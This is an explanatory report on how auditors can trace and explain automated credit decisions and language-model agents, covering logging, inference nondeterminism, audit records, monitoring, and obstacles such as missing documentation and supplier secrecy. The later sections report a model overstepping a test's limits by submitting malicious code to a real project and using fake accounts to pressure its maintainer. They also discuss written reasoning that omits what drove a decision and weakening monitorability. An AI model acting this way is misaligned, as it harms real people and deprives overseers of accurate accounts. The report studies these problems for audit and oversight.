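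An auditor who cites an explanation in a report should be able to state what kind of evidence it is:

| Method | Evidence of | Not evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model | The rule that the documented model applies to everyone | That the software runs the same model, or that the rule is fair |
| SHAP | How the gap between one score and the average of a stated group divides among the inputs | What causes people to default, or what the applicant should change |
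| LIME | How the score reacts to small changes near one applicant, if repeated runs agree | How the model treats other applicants, or exactly how it calculated this score |
| Counterfactual | That a particular change would have altered the result in the stored version of the system | That this is the only such change, or that it will work in future |
| Reason code | What the bank told the applicant | The actual reason, until somebody recalculates it and checks the business rules |
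| Internal features | That a model's activations contain information about a concept | That this information caused the decision, unless changing it changes the output |

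## How can decisions by language models and AI agents be traced?

Unlike a credit model, which turns a fixed list of numbers into a score, a language model works with text, much of it from people and systems other than the applicant. Suppose the bank starts using a language model to read letters in which self-employed applicants explain their income. The model has to answer "stable", "unstable" or "refer to an officer", and the loan software acts on the answer.

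An auditor who has only the letter cannot tell why the answer was "unstable". The bank's software first adds instructions that a programmer wrote, for instance to treat income as stable if it varied by less than 20% over two years. It then searches the bank's documents and adds two paragraphs of credit policy. This combined text, the prompt, goes to the model, which may run on a supplier's computers. The model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible token at each position. The software then either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or always takes the most likely one.

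The answer can change if a programmer rewords the instructions, if the search finds a different paragraph, or if the supplier replaces the model. None of these changes would show up in a record that contains only the letter and the answer.

### What to store beyond an ordinary decision record

| Part | What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The complete text that the model received, and the version of the instructions | The auditor cannot see the 20% rule |
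| Retrieved documents | The passages themselves, their versions and the search query | A link opens today's credit policy, which the bank changed in June |
| Earlier messages | The conversation so far, including anything the software shortened or removed | An instruction from ten messages earlier may have affected the answer |
| Tools | The tools available to the model, and each call with its inputs, result and time | Nobody can check an exchange rate that the model looked up |
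| Model | The supplier's exact version identifier, or the hash of the model file | One product name can stand for several successive models |
| Sampling settings | The random seed, the length limit and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is | A replay may use more randomness than the original |
| Serving software | The software version and the type of processor, if known | Rounding differences have no explanation |
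| Raw output | The model's text before other software converts it into a category | A faulty program may have read "not unstable" as "unstable" |

The same policy paragraph may appear in thousands of prompts. The bank can store the paragraph once and keep its hash in each record, as long as it can still reconstruct the exact prompt.

A supplier's model is harder to preserve. The bank can record the version identifier, but it cannot archive a model that runs only on the supplier's computers, so it cannot replay a decision once the supplier withdraws that version. Some products also use a model name that always refers to the newest version. With these, the bank could send the same fifty test letters every day and keep the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that the supplier had changed something, and would give an auditor an approximate date for the change.

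### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The same prompt often gives different answers even when the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. With random choice switched off, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

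The differences begin with rounding. When a computer adds the same numbers in a different order, the sum can come out slightly different, as can happen when a credit model is retrained. A large language model performs billions of additions for every token.

Thinking Machines found that results vary because servers process requests from many users together, in batches that keep changing. Engineers had often assumed that the cores of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times and therefore add numbers in a random order, but a server that handles exactly the same set of requests twice produces exactly the same results. In a large batch, each core can work through complete sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would have nothing to do, so the program divides a long sum among several cores and combines their results at the end. This changes the order in which the numbers are added,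 which changes the rounding. If two tokens have almost the same probability, the difference can be enough to reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text then builds on a different word.

An applicant's letter could therefore receive one answer on a busy Monday morning and another on Sunday night, even if the bank changed nothing. Storing a better prompt would not prevent this, because the difference comes from other customers' requests.

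To remove the effect, Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that involve long sums, so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. The hardest to rewrite was attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. A standard program might divide 1,000 entries into four parts of 250 when it needs four cores, and into a different number of parts at other times. The new program always uses parts of 256 entries, so in this example the last part has the remaining 232. After these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

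The repeatable software was slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, the usual software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the usual software. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the programs, so the delay could probably be reduced. A bank that reads a few hundred letters a day would hardly notice it, but a supplier with millions of users would need many more processors.

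Answers are also exactly repeatable only with the same combination of hardware and software. The published code does not guarantee repeatability for every model, since several smaller models have still given different answers to identical requests. A bank that relies on repeatable answers should therefore test for them on its own machines, with long prompts and varying numbers of simultaneous requests.

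### What replay can still prove

An auditor can still repeat much of what the system does around the language model. The auditor can rebuild the prompt from the stored letter, instructions and policy paragraphs, and can put the stored answer into the loan software to check that it leads to the recorded decision. Only the step in which the model writes its answer needs a different kind of test.

Suppose the recorded answer is "unstable". The auditor sends the stored prompt 100 times and gets "unstable" 64 times and "refer to an officer" 36 times. The recorded answer is plausible, but the applicant's result depended partly on chance. The product owner has to decide whether that is acceptable to the bank, because it is a question about the specification. If "unstable" never comes up in 100 runs, its true rate is probably below 3%. It is then likely that the record is missing something, such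 as a retrieved paragraph, or that the supplier has changed the model.

If the bank runs the model itself, the auditor can test the record more directly by giving the model the stored prompt and answer and reading the probability of each token in the answer. Suppose random sampling was turned off and the record contains "unstable", but the model gives that word a probability of 0.4999 and "stable" 0.5000. Rounding could explain why the software picked "unstable". If the probabilities were instead 0.02 and 0.97, rounding could not explain it, so the recorded answer must have come from a different model, prompt or setting, or somebody must have altered it.

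Repeated runs also help identify what influenced the answer. Suppose the applicant's letter mentions parental leave. The auditor deletes that sentence and repeats the 100 runs, and the number of "unstable" answers falls from 64 to 21. The drop is far too large to be chance, so mentioning parental leave makes this system more likely to call her income unstable. That would be a serious finding about the system, but it does not prove that the sentence decided her case, because the model sometimes answers "unstable" without it.

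### One request, two organisations

A single answer from a language model is fairly easy to trace, because the bank knows which prompt produced it. An agent's decision is harder to trace, because the agent uses the results of one step to decide on the next and may pass part of the task to another agent. For example, when a self-employed translator applies to borrow €8,000, the bank's agent prepares the decision and an outside company's agent checks her income.

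| Step | What happens | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A loan officer starts the bank's agent | The officer's name, the time and the application number |
| 2 | The agent reads the application and searches the credit policy | Both queries and the passages they returned |
| 3 | It sends her bank statements to the company with the request "confirm regular income" | The request, under the bank's reference number |
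| 4 | The company's agent calls a tool that sorts her payments into income and private transfers | An entry in the company's log, under a different number, which the company deletes after 30 days |
| 5 | The company's agent replies "€1,700 a month" | The figure, without an explanation |
| 6 | The bank's agent runs the credit model, which gives 0.36 | A complete decision record |
| 7 | The agent sends a refusal from the officer's account | A letter that appears to come from the officer |

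She actually earns €2,500 a month. The company's tool had counted payments from a foreign client as private transfers. Five months later, an auditor replays step 6, gets 0.36 again and finds nothing wrong with the credit model. The error happened in step 4, but the company has deleted that log. Even if the log still existed, nothing would connect its reference number to the bank's.

The bank is also missing two pieces of information. Nobody can tell why its agent asked for "regular" income, because the software discarded the agent's working text when the task ended. The company could reasonably reply that the foreign client paid irregularly and that its own agent did what the bank requested. The records also do not show whether the officer saw the refusal, because the bank's agent used the officer's account in step 7.

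Solozobov identifies the same three problems in systems with several agents: the decision consists of many smaller ones, the evidence is stored in separate places, and nobody is clearly responsible for the result. He rated how many of the six parts of his decision record different systems would produce without extra logging: five for systems of fixed rules, three for a model combined with rules, one for a model with human review, and none for systems of several agents. These ratings are his own judgements, not measurements, and he excludes simpler agents with a fixed set of steps. He expects additional logging to make four of the six parts partly recoverable, but only if every agent in the chain can supply the records, and the operator of a commercial model may refuse to provide them.

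An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, including auditability. Authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards. The agent's developer should build logging that covers each tool call and its result, rejected plans, and the influence of retrieved information. The deployer has to adapt this logging to its own use and protect the logs. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep the audit trail coherent across organisations.

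In the translator's case that would be the bank. It could attach one reference number to the whole task and require the company, by contract, to log that number, keep its records as long as the bank does, and return the list of payments it counted. The bank could also give its agent a separate account that shows whom the agent is acting for. These measures are easy to set up at the start, but they can't be added after a refusal has been disputed.

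### Audit records and ordinary logs

Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary software logs are not enough for an audit. Programmers write log messages to help them find faults. They choose what to include, and the wording can differ between programs. An audit record is meant to let someone establish later what the system did and under whose authority. It has the same fields for every decision, makes alterations detectable, and can be understood by a reader who has only some of the records.

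In Tallam's design, one component evaluates every action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. It can allow or stop the action, change its details, reduce the agent's permissions or refer the action to a human. Four other components, which control the network, identities, devices and data, then enforce the decision and report whether they succeeded. The audit record combines these reports with the decision, the policy clauses behind it, the full chain of delegation, and references to related records.

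The chain of delegation matters because an agent may do only what everybody above it may do. If *K*₀, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the sets of permissions of the loan officer, the bank's agent and the company's agent, the last agent's effective permissions are the ones that appear in all three sets:

*K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ *K*₂

| Permission | Officer (*K*₀) | Bank's agent (*K*₁) | Company's agent (*K*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
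| Read bank statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the loan file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order an income check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send a refusal | Yes | No | No |

Under this scheme, the bank's agent could not have sent the letter in step 7 by itself. The auditor also learns, without seeing any of the company's agent's logs, that this agent could read her statements but could not open her loan file. Tallam wants incomplete records to support such conclusions by setting an outer limit on what the agents could have done. They should also show missing records as missing, so that nobody assumes nothing happened. In a test with a thousand artificial workflows, the method never left out an action that had taken place.

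The limit applies only to actions that pass through the controlling component. The bank can restrict which of its data the company's agent receives, but it cannot restrict how the company sorts payments on its own computers. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

The design uses fixed rules to decide what is permitted, so an auditor can replay its decisions exactly. The same delegation chain, proposed action, policy and session state always give the same decision, even if the language model would propose a different action next time.

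Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, measured how much a fuller record adds. His system chooses between several possible ways of reaching a goal and stores the options, the reasons for rejecting any of them and the final choice. He compared this record with the log of an ordinary checking program, which receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it, and asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each:

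| Question | Brain API record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The result of six against two is weaker evidence than it seems. Chernov wrote the questions himself, and several concern alternatives, which the ordinary program never receives and so cannot log. The test covered ten decisions about settings for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers, and involved no working AI agents. The new record earned full marks even though it lacked the circumstances at the time of the decision and the steps of the chosen plan, both of which Chernov's definition requires.

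The last question should also be interpreted more strictly. Chernov confirmed that in all ten cases the system had chosen the highest-ranked option that the record marked as permitted. This shows that each record is internally consistent, but the check would still succeed if the system had wrongly marked an option as permitted.

The questions are still useful for an audit. Suppose the bank's agent could have asked the translator for her tax return instead of using the outside company. A record of that option would show that a better check was available, and might show why the agent did not choose it.

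### Is written reasoning evidence of why an agent acted?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. For example, an agent assessing a credit application might write, "The company confirms only €1,700. That is too low for €8,000, so I will prepare a refusal." This text appears to give auditors the explanation they lack with ordinary credit models.

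*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, argues for monitoring the text in which models reason. If a model plans in human language, people or other programs can read the plan and look for signs of intent to misbehave. The researchers acknowledge that this method, like every other known method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour.

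An auditor has other reasons to keep the text. It can help the auditor decide where to look, for example by showing that the agent relied on the company's figure and ignored the tax return in the file. It also dates from the time of the decision. If somebody asks the agent in October why it refused the loan in March, the model generates a new explanation from whatever information it receives then, and that explanation may have little to do with the original run.

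The written reasoning may still leave out something that affected the decision. To test this, an auditor can add information that should be irrelevant, then check whether the decision changes and whether the information appears in the reasoning. Suppose an agent refuses 30 of 100 test applications, then refuses 55 after the auditor adds a note to each file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. Apart from random variation, which the auditor can measure by repeating the runs without the note, the note must have changed at least 25 decisions. If it appears in the reasoning for only 10 of the 55 refusals, then it changed at least 15 decisions without appearing in the reasoning.

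A model can also give a reason that played no part in its decision. Solozobov therefore wants to pair each written reason with evidence from a check that can be shown to have run. If the agent writes that it refused a loan because the amount exceeded a limit, the log should contain the program's comparison of the amount with the limit.

How much a model has to write down to solve a problem depends partly on how it was trained. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out steps, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written steps. Later training by trial and reward, or on text from other models, could increase their control over their written reasoning. Neither ability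 proves that a model hides anything, and OpenAI calls both imperfect measures, but it expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, which makes written reasoning a less complete record of why they act.

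### Replaying an incident to test an explanation

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate an agent's reasoning after one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026, it asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The attempt caused no harm.

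The records showed what the model had done but not why. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that explained its conduct, the main fault would be a mistaken belief about the test, and describing the situation more clearly should help.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by building simulated copies of the original test, in which no real person was at risk. They changed what the model knew about its situation and observed whether it still attacked. They also asked it about the limits of its task. In these replays, too, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target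 was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

The model's written belief is therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour. The evidence is incomplete, because the model answers direct questions in a separate run and may process the same facts differently during a task. It may also have noticed that the copies were simulated. But if its stated belief had controlled its behaviour, a clear statement that the target was real should have made some difference. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, although the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it thought the situation was simulated.

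AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so both investigators had a stake in the findings. Their separate reports at least let readers compare accounts from organisations with different interests.

An auditor can use the same approach on the bank's agent with far less effort. If the agent wrote that it refused the translator because of her low income, the auditor changes the income in the company's reply from €1,700 to €2,500 in a copy of the system and runs the task 100 times with each figure. If refusals fall from 90 to 5, income matters as much as the written reason suggests. If they fall only to 85, the auditor has to look for another cause, even if the written reason is plausible.

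## What makes it hard to explain a model to auditors?

An audit can stall long before anyone compares an agent's written reasons with its behaviour. The data scientist who built the model may have left, the supplier may refuse to show the training data, or the organisation may not know that it uses the system. Researchers have interviewed developers and auditors about these obstacles, and public auditors have counted some of them, but there is much less evidence about which remedies work.

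### Missing documents and ambiguous words

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou et al., 2022) gives the double meaning of "performance" as an example of how data scientists and software engineers misunderstand each other. The same word can mislead an auditor. Suppose the auditor asks whether anybody tested a credit model's performance before its launch. The data scientist says yes, meaning that the model ranked defaulters well. The software engineer also says yes, meaning that it returned each score within a fifth of a second. The auditor records that two people confirmed the test, although they were talking about different tests.

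The researchers interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations that build products with machine learning, most of them outside the largest technology companies. In several organisations they could speak to only one person, so they heard only one side of any dispute. They also interviewed few managers and no clients. Ten interviewees commented on a draft of the results and broadly agreed with it.

Many interviewees worked with data that nobody had properly described. One had tables with up to 10,000 inputs, and complained that other teams kept adding more and "no one really cares". People kept the missing details in their heads. In one organisation, poor documentation meant that knowledge, and even a model, disappeared when staff left. Participants from five organisations said that colleagues did not keep earlier versions of data and models the way programmers do with code. If the bank worked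 this way, an auditor could not replay the March refusal, even with the staff's help.

The criteria for an audit can be equally hard to find. In 13 of the 28 organisations, developers built the model first and designed the product around it, so what the model could do usually shaped the requirements. Such requirements are a weak standard for an audit. If a bank's model identifies 78% of future defaulters and the product owner then sets the target at 75%, the model is bound to pass. Requirements also rarely went beyond accuracy and data security, and only two of the model developers said they had received any about fairness.

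Nahar and colleagues recommend joint training in terminology, written requirements, and agreements between teams on data quality. They drew these ideas from the interviews and other research, and did not test them. Two organisations in which the product and model teams worked in parallel reported fewer problems, but two are too few to show that working in parallel was the reason. An auditor can avoid much of the confusion by asking for the test result itself, with the date, the data and the formula, instead of asking whether a test took place.

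Auditors describe similar gaps. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, by Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, draws on interviews conducted between April and August 2022 with 34 people who audit AI systems or their governance. They worked for 23 organisations in seven countries, and 18 of these organisations audited other companies rather than themselves. They said their clients often had no list of their models and could not explain how they had collected their data or why they had made particular choices. In the loan case, the bank would be unable to find the person who weighed lost customers against defaults when it set the limit at 0.30.

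One auditor described friction between data scientists, who wanted to keep the discussion technical, and other teams. She considered the project a success because she made the data scientists explain their work in words compliance staff and managers could understand. Other auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to build basic inventories and documentation. Schiff and colleagues credit them with some success, though the evidence comes from the auditors themselves. All the auditors worked in the private sector and spoke before the AI Act became law, and two thirds of the people the researchers contacted did not take part.

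### Do auditors have the skills?

An organisation may have good documentation but nobody on the audit team who can use it. Doong and Razli (2025), in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, brought together six senior internal audit managers from different industries in Malaysia. Four had an IT audit team, but only one, a vice president in financial services, had included AI in the scope of audits. That manager's company had spent years developing its own audit programme and list of risks and controls.

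A manager at a technology company wanted to start auditing AI with one of the Big Four accounting firms. The firm admitted it was not confident it could do the work, so the company postponed the audit. A vice president was worried because the company's external auditor had announced that it would examine AI. "We have no clue what exactly they will do," the vice president said. The vice president used published frameworks partly to help defend the company's approach.

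Inaction had other causes besides lack of skill. The manager from healthcare focused on compliance risks for which the authorities had already imposed penalties. Another manager said it was hard to challenge a business department without being able to quantify the risk.

This was a single online discussion of about 90 minutes, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Some of the results are also hard to interpret. For example, the paper lists the manager from the car industry as not exploring AI, but quotes the same manager on working closely with an AI team before the company completed a tool.

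The managers wanted more practical training, and some had begun to hire people with a background in both IT and accounting. Doong and Razli did not examine whether either step improved audits. An audit department could test the training by giving its staff a small credit model with a planted fault, such as two swapped formulas, beforehand and a model with a comparable fault afterwards. If two of ten auditors find the first fault and eight find the second, the training has probably helped.

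### Many tools for testing, few for the rest

Auditors can choose from hundreds of software packages, checklists and guides. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 of them and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. They sorted the tools by the work they support:

| Work | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards, assessing oneself against them and documenting systems | 184 |
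| Measuring accuracy or fairness, and explaining outputs | 116 |
| Finding systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Collecting data about a system independently | 42 |
| Campaigning for changes after an audit | 13 |
| Getting controlled access to a company's models or data | 12 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools support several kinds of work. Another count in the same paper is slightly higher. With either count, the first two rows contain most of the tools.

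The survey found no tool made for managing or cleaning the data in an audit, although this work takes a lot of time. An auditor at a government agency estimated that 90% of the work is finding out what the tables and columns mean, whether it makes sense to join them, and what one can measure with them. A fairness tool still calculates a result, without a warning, if nobody has established whether a column called "income" means income before or after tax.

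Tools for explaining models are also more often proprietary, at 42% compared with 22% of all the tools. An auditor who cannot read a tool's code has to trust its supplier's account of how it calculates an attribution. This is less of a problem for SHAP, the most popular tool for analysing models on GitHub, because its code is public. Several interviewees also doubted whether popular tools measured anything valid, because the methods themselves can give misleading results.

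Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Without a shared framework, two auditors could run the same fairness software on the same bank but examine different periods, customers and decisions.

The list of 390 tools is incomplete. The researchers searched in English, mostly found Western products, and stopped in September 2023. They also counted journalists' investigations of social networks as audits, so the list includes campaigning tools that a bank's internal auditors would have little use for. They recommend publishing the tools' code and doing more work on the neglected tasks, but they did not compare audits done with and without better tools. For tracing a loan refusal, a decision record with clearly defined fields would probably save more time than another way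 of measuring fairness.

### Ordinary management problems at AstraZeneca

In late 2021, the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca commissioned an outside firm to audit its rules and a selection of its projects against its published principles for using AI. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. The company had money and experienced statisticians, and they found that its main difficulties were ones common in managing any large organisation.

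The company first had to decide what the audit covered. One manager said his department had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis using long-established statistical techniques. The Dutch probation service said much the same of OxRec. The internal audit department feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unexamined, while some managers and statisticians objected that a broad one would add controls to methods that already worked well.

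AstraZeneca gave its staff examples instead of a general definition. The rules cover an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. Staff could use such examples to judge their own systems, but the company still had no full inventory, so the auditors relied on the business departments to choose which projects to examine more closely. The findings on those projects may therefore not hold for the rest.

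Departments also understood "risk" differently. Research staff thought of patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. The company took more than six months to agree on its principles and another year to introduce them, but during the audit, people in some parts of the organisation still had not heard of the document that explained them.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work, but nobody tested a model or reviewed its code or data. One employee said of the questions about documentation, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". Mökander and Floridi reply that an audit of processes needs less confidential information and can improve future systems as well as present ones. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is better management, but the auditors could not have said whether any system calculated correctly.

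The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and to introduce controls. The auditors also learned more from open questions than they would have from a checklist. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether AstraZeneca's systems behaved better afterwards. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research through his university, which the paper discloses. He and Floridi took notes instead of recording the interviews, so nobody can check their interpretation against a transcript.

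### Systems that nobody has listed

The Netherlands Court of Audit selected nine algorithms from nine public bodies and tested them against a set of basic requirements. Three met them all (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so an auditor there could not rule out that somebody had changed the model or its inputs without permission.

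The Court looked for algorithms with a large effect on people and a high risk of misuse, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fail. The nine also included simple programs, such as one that sends traffic fines to the right address.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI systems. It counted 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which only 5% appeared in the public Algorithm Register. But that total includes 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already abandoned. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 120 were in regular use. Five per cent of 433 is about 22 systems, so even if all of those were in regular use, about 98 of the 120 would have been missing from the register. Some of these omissions were legitimate because, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes,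 organisations do not have to register every AI system.

The register grew from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 in September, according to the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). This count cannot be used to update the 5% figure, because it includes algorithms from municipalities and other public bodies, and nobody knows how many there are in total. The ministry decided against a legal duty to register for the time being, and asked the central government's internal auditors to check whether the entries are complete and of good quality. The auditors will have to check sources other than the register, since OxRec's entry omitted its known faults.

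An auditor can estimate how many systems a list lacks by compiling a second one independently. Suppose the bank's inventory contains 60 models. The auditor searches supplier invoices and deployment records and finds 40 models, of which 30 are in the inventory. The inventory therefore seems to include about three quarters of the bank's models, which puts the total at

60 / 0.75 = 80

The inventory is missing about 20 models, ten of which the auditor has already found. This estimate is probably too low, because a model an employee built in a spreadsheet may appear in neither source.

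The Court of Audit saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low-risk, since the AI Act imposes far fewer duties on such systems. An auditor should therefore examine a sample of the systems that an organisation calls low-risk, as well as those it has already identified as dangerous.

Even a listed system may have no standard to judge it by. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set any goals. They had not compared the opportunities and risks of more than half of the systems.

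Smaller public bodies have fewer people to explain and audit their models. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that municipal organisations had limited oversight of their own AI systems, and that the local audit offices meant to help councillors control them had limited capacity and expertise. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also observed that smaller organisations tend to lag behind, and called for more investment in the national register and in supervisors. Auditors in a small municipality can use the register to learn that a system exists, but someone still has to examine it.

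### When the supplier holds the evidence

A complete inventory does not help much if the important records belong to another company. Suppose the bank bought its credit model, and the supplier holds the training data and test results. The bank still owes the applicant an explanation. In the AstraZeneca audit, the auditors asked about the data behind a system that involved an outside partner. The employee responsible answered, "We don't have access to that data", and said attempts to get it had failed. AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees, so it presumably had more bargaining power than most customers.

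The Dutch audit of nine algorithms found a similar weakness at two public bodies, which had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not check for itself whether its algorithm assessed the quality of passport photographs correctly. If the algorithm had rejected more photographs of people with dark skin, for example, the office would have learned this only from complaints or from the supplier.

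How much an auditor can establish depends on the kind of access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish between sending queries to a model, examining its internal workings, and receiving information from outside the model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. For a bought credit model, the differences would be these:

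| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the current model scores invented or real applicants, and which changes would alter a decision | Whether the same model was in use in March, and whether it treats test queries like real ones |
| The model file and its code | The exact calculation, and whether a stored March version gives 0.34 | Which loans the developers left out of the training, and why they chose these inputs |
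| Documents and staff | The purpose, the training data, known faults and rejected alternatives | Whether the model that the bank uses matches the description |
| All of these | Whether the description, the file and the behaviour agree | Facts that nobody recorded or remembers |

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires access to a model's internals, not just queries, because this access allows stronger tests and more reliable explanations. They suggest protecting the developer's secrets with technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work in a secure room. They base their argument more on what known techniques can do than on a comparison of real audits with different levels of access.

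Some external auditors see advantages in working without inside access. A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed called such access a possible "trap", because the company decides what the visitor sees, while the system affects people through its outputs. This is a good argument for staying outside when investigating patterns, such as whether a lender offers women lower credit limits, but not when reconstructing the March refusal.

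Outside auditors also depend on the company to tolerate their work. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using data donated by users to study its advertising. It first suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, and withdrew that claim only after the agency called it inaccurate. Several auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they feared legal action for collecting data without a platform's permission.

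### What a contract can secure

The Netherlands Court of Audit advises public bodies to put supplier agreements in writing and continually monitor whether suppliers keep them. Mökander and Floridi want companies to apply the same requirements to bought systems as to their own, because departments could otherwise avoid the rules by outsourcing their riskiest projects. They would add these requirements to existing purchasing procedures rather than create a new layer of approval.

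For the bank's credit model, useful clauses might include the following:

| The supplier agrees to | The auditor can then |
|---|---|
| State the exact model version with every score and announce changes in advance | Tell whether two applicants faced the same model |
| Keep every version for as long as applicants can challenge its decisions, or deposit copies with a neutral third party | Replay an old refusal even if the supplier goes bankrupt |
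| Repeat a decision on request within ten working days | Test a score without receiving the model |
| Show its test results and make engineers available for questions | Check whether the tests included applicants like the bank's |
| Require the same from its own suppliers | Follow an error beyond the first company |

The contract's wording has to be precise. One interviewee told Nahar and colleagues that labelling companies, which mark up training examples, produced widely different labels from the same instructions because the instructions were unclear. A clause promising "reasonable cooperation with audits" could cause a similar disagreement. The bank should test the contract soon after signing by asking the supplier to repeat one old decision.

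Neither the Dutch audit nor the AstraZeneca study measured whether better contracts led to better evidence. Nahar and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that they might, since teams that hired their own data collectors could set the terms and were noticeably more satisfied than those that had to accept whatever data another team gave them. A customer usually has the most influence before it signs, but a small bank that buys a standard product may never have much. Several small banks could together demand the same clauses or pay for one examination of the supplier.

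### Evidence that the public cannot see

A supplier that will not disclose its trade secrets to a customer may still show them to a reviewer who promises confidentiality. EU law uses a similar arrangement for disputes about automated decisions, in which an authority or court examines the alleged trade secret and decides how much the affected person may learn. A voluntary reviewer cannot order disclosure, and the public may have to accept the reviewer's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

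An October 2026 review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, illustrates the problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong aims. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

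In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up their own work. That reason may be legitimate, but it leaves other researchers unable to check the estimate against the main evidence. They have to rely on METR's competence and honesty, as readers of the pymetrics audit had to rely on those of the university researchers.

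A reviewer can reduce this dependence by marking each conclusion that relies on withheld evidence and saying whether the missing material makes the company look better or worse. METR did the latter in October. A second reviewer with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish only whether the results agree. Before starting, the reviewer should also settle who decides on redactions. If the audited company makes the final decision, the published report should at least state how much the company removed and why.

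### Who pays, and who has to act

A company that pays for an audit can influence it without asking for a false result. The external auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed negotiated the scope with their clients and often hoped for further work, including consulting. One was pleased to have removed 20 inputs from a client's model and adjusted its settings, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. The change may well have helped applicants, but if the same auditor later certifies the model as fair, they are assessing their own work.

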